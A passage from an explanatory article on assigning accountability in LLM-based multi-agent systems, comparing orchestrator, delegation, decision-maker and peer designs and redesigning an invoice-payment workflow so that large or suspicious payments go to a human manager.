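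A company can also set the allowed relationships between agents in advance. Becattini, Verdecchia and Vicario's *An Accountability-Based Architectural Tactic for Agent Cooperation in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a design in which a catalog lists which types of agent may give work to which others. The software rejects any relationship outside the catalog and logs each new one. Each relationship can include measurable duties, such as writing tests that cover at least 85% of the code. It's harder to write a measurable duty to notice suspicious invoices.

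The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published in January, advises organizations to define who is responsible for what, among their own staff and with outside vendors. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that this includes agreeing with parties such as model developers on how to divide risks and obligations. An update in May added best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems and other companies' agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

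IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch everything agents do. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether approvers are still effective. The audits matter because a named approver without the time or power to stop a payment would take the blame for an error they couldn't prevent.

### Choosing between the designs

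Designers have four main options. In each, an agent's owner answers for what the agent was supposed to do.

| Design | What it records | Who answers | Cost in speed and bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator | Plans, assignments and results in one log, often without the subagents' own work | The orchestrator's owner for the whole task, and each subagent's owner for its part | Every change of plan goes through one agent, and the work stops if that agent fails |
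| Local delegators | The terms, version and state of each handoff, but no overall trace | The delegatee's owner for the work, and the delegator's owner for managing and checking it | Agents must negotiate and verify each handoff, which can be slow in small teams |
| A decision-maker named for each task | Which agent had the final say and, if the company requires it, the evidence it received | The decision-maker's owner for the decision | Tasks can queue for a busy decision-maker, and its mistakes may go unchecked |
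| Plain peers | Messages and votes, scattered among the agents | Unclear unless the company decides beforehand | No central queue, but agents may wait for locks, duplicate work or avoid hard tasks |

Naming a decision-maker for each task best fits the theorem on elected dictatorship, so it avoids responsibility gaps in yes/no decisions. The designs can be combined, and most companies would probably do best to name a decision-maker for irreversible steps and leave the agents more freedom elsewhere. It hardly matters if several agents share responsibility for a bad draft, because it is easy to fix, but a payment to a forger is much harder to reverse.

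### Redesigning the invoice vote

In the peer version of the forged invoice case, any two yes votes released the 40,000 euros. Voting is a poor way to catch this forgery because the evidence may be divided between the agents. The lookup agent has the account number on the supplier's record, the checking agent has the number on the invoice, and neither number looks wrong by itself.

Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this kind. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among them. After a discussion, the majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

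The company could therefore replace the vote with one decision-maker that receives all the evidence. Suppose it makes the payment agent responsible for deciding on each invoice and names its payments manager as that agent's owner. The process would work like this:

1. The payment agent asks the lookup agent for a copy of the supplier's record, including the account number and the date it last changed.
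2. Once the record arrives, the checking agent has to report the account numbers on the record and the invoice, and whether they match.
3. The payment agent checks that both results meet the agreed criteria. The reply "no problems" would meet neither.
4. The payment agent decides by itself if the invoice is for less than 10,000 euros, the numbers match and the supplier's number hasn't changed in the past 30 days. The manager decides on all other invoices, including any for which the evidence never arrives.

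The forged invoice would go to the manager because of its size. If the supplier's record still had the genuine account number, the manager would see that it differed from the one on the invoice. If the forger had tricked a clerk into changing the record a week earlier, the account numbers would match, but the manager would see the recent change and could call the supplier using the phone number from an old contract.

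The main drawback is the demand on the manager's time. If the company receives 300 invoices an hour and 2% need the manager's decision, the manager has ten minutes for each. At 20%, the manager has one minute for each and may start approving them without looking properly. The company would then have to raise the 10,000 euro limit, accept later payments or hire another manager. Genuine suppliers who have just changed banks will also wait longer for their money.

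If a forged invoice still got through, the records would give the company a better starting point for assigning responsibility. If the lookup agent had copied the wrong account number, its vendor would have broken a written term, and the payment agent's owner would have to explain why that agent accepted the result. But if the forger had altered the record and the company had never asked for the date of its last change, both agents would have met their written terms, and the person who approved those terms would have to answer for the omission. The version number would show which terms applied that day.

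The records still wouldn't prove that the broken term caused the loss, because the payment agent might have ignored a correct report too. The company could find out only by rerunning the decision.
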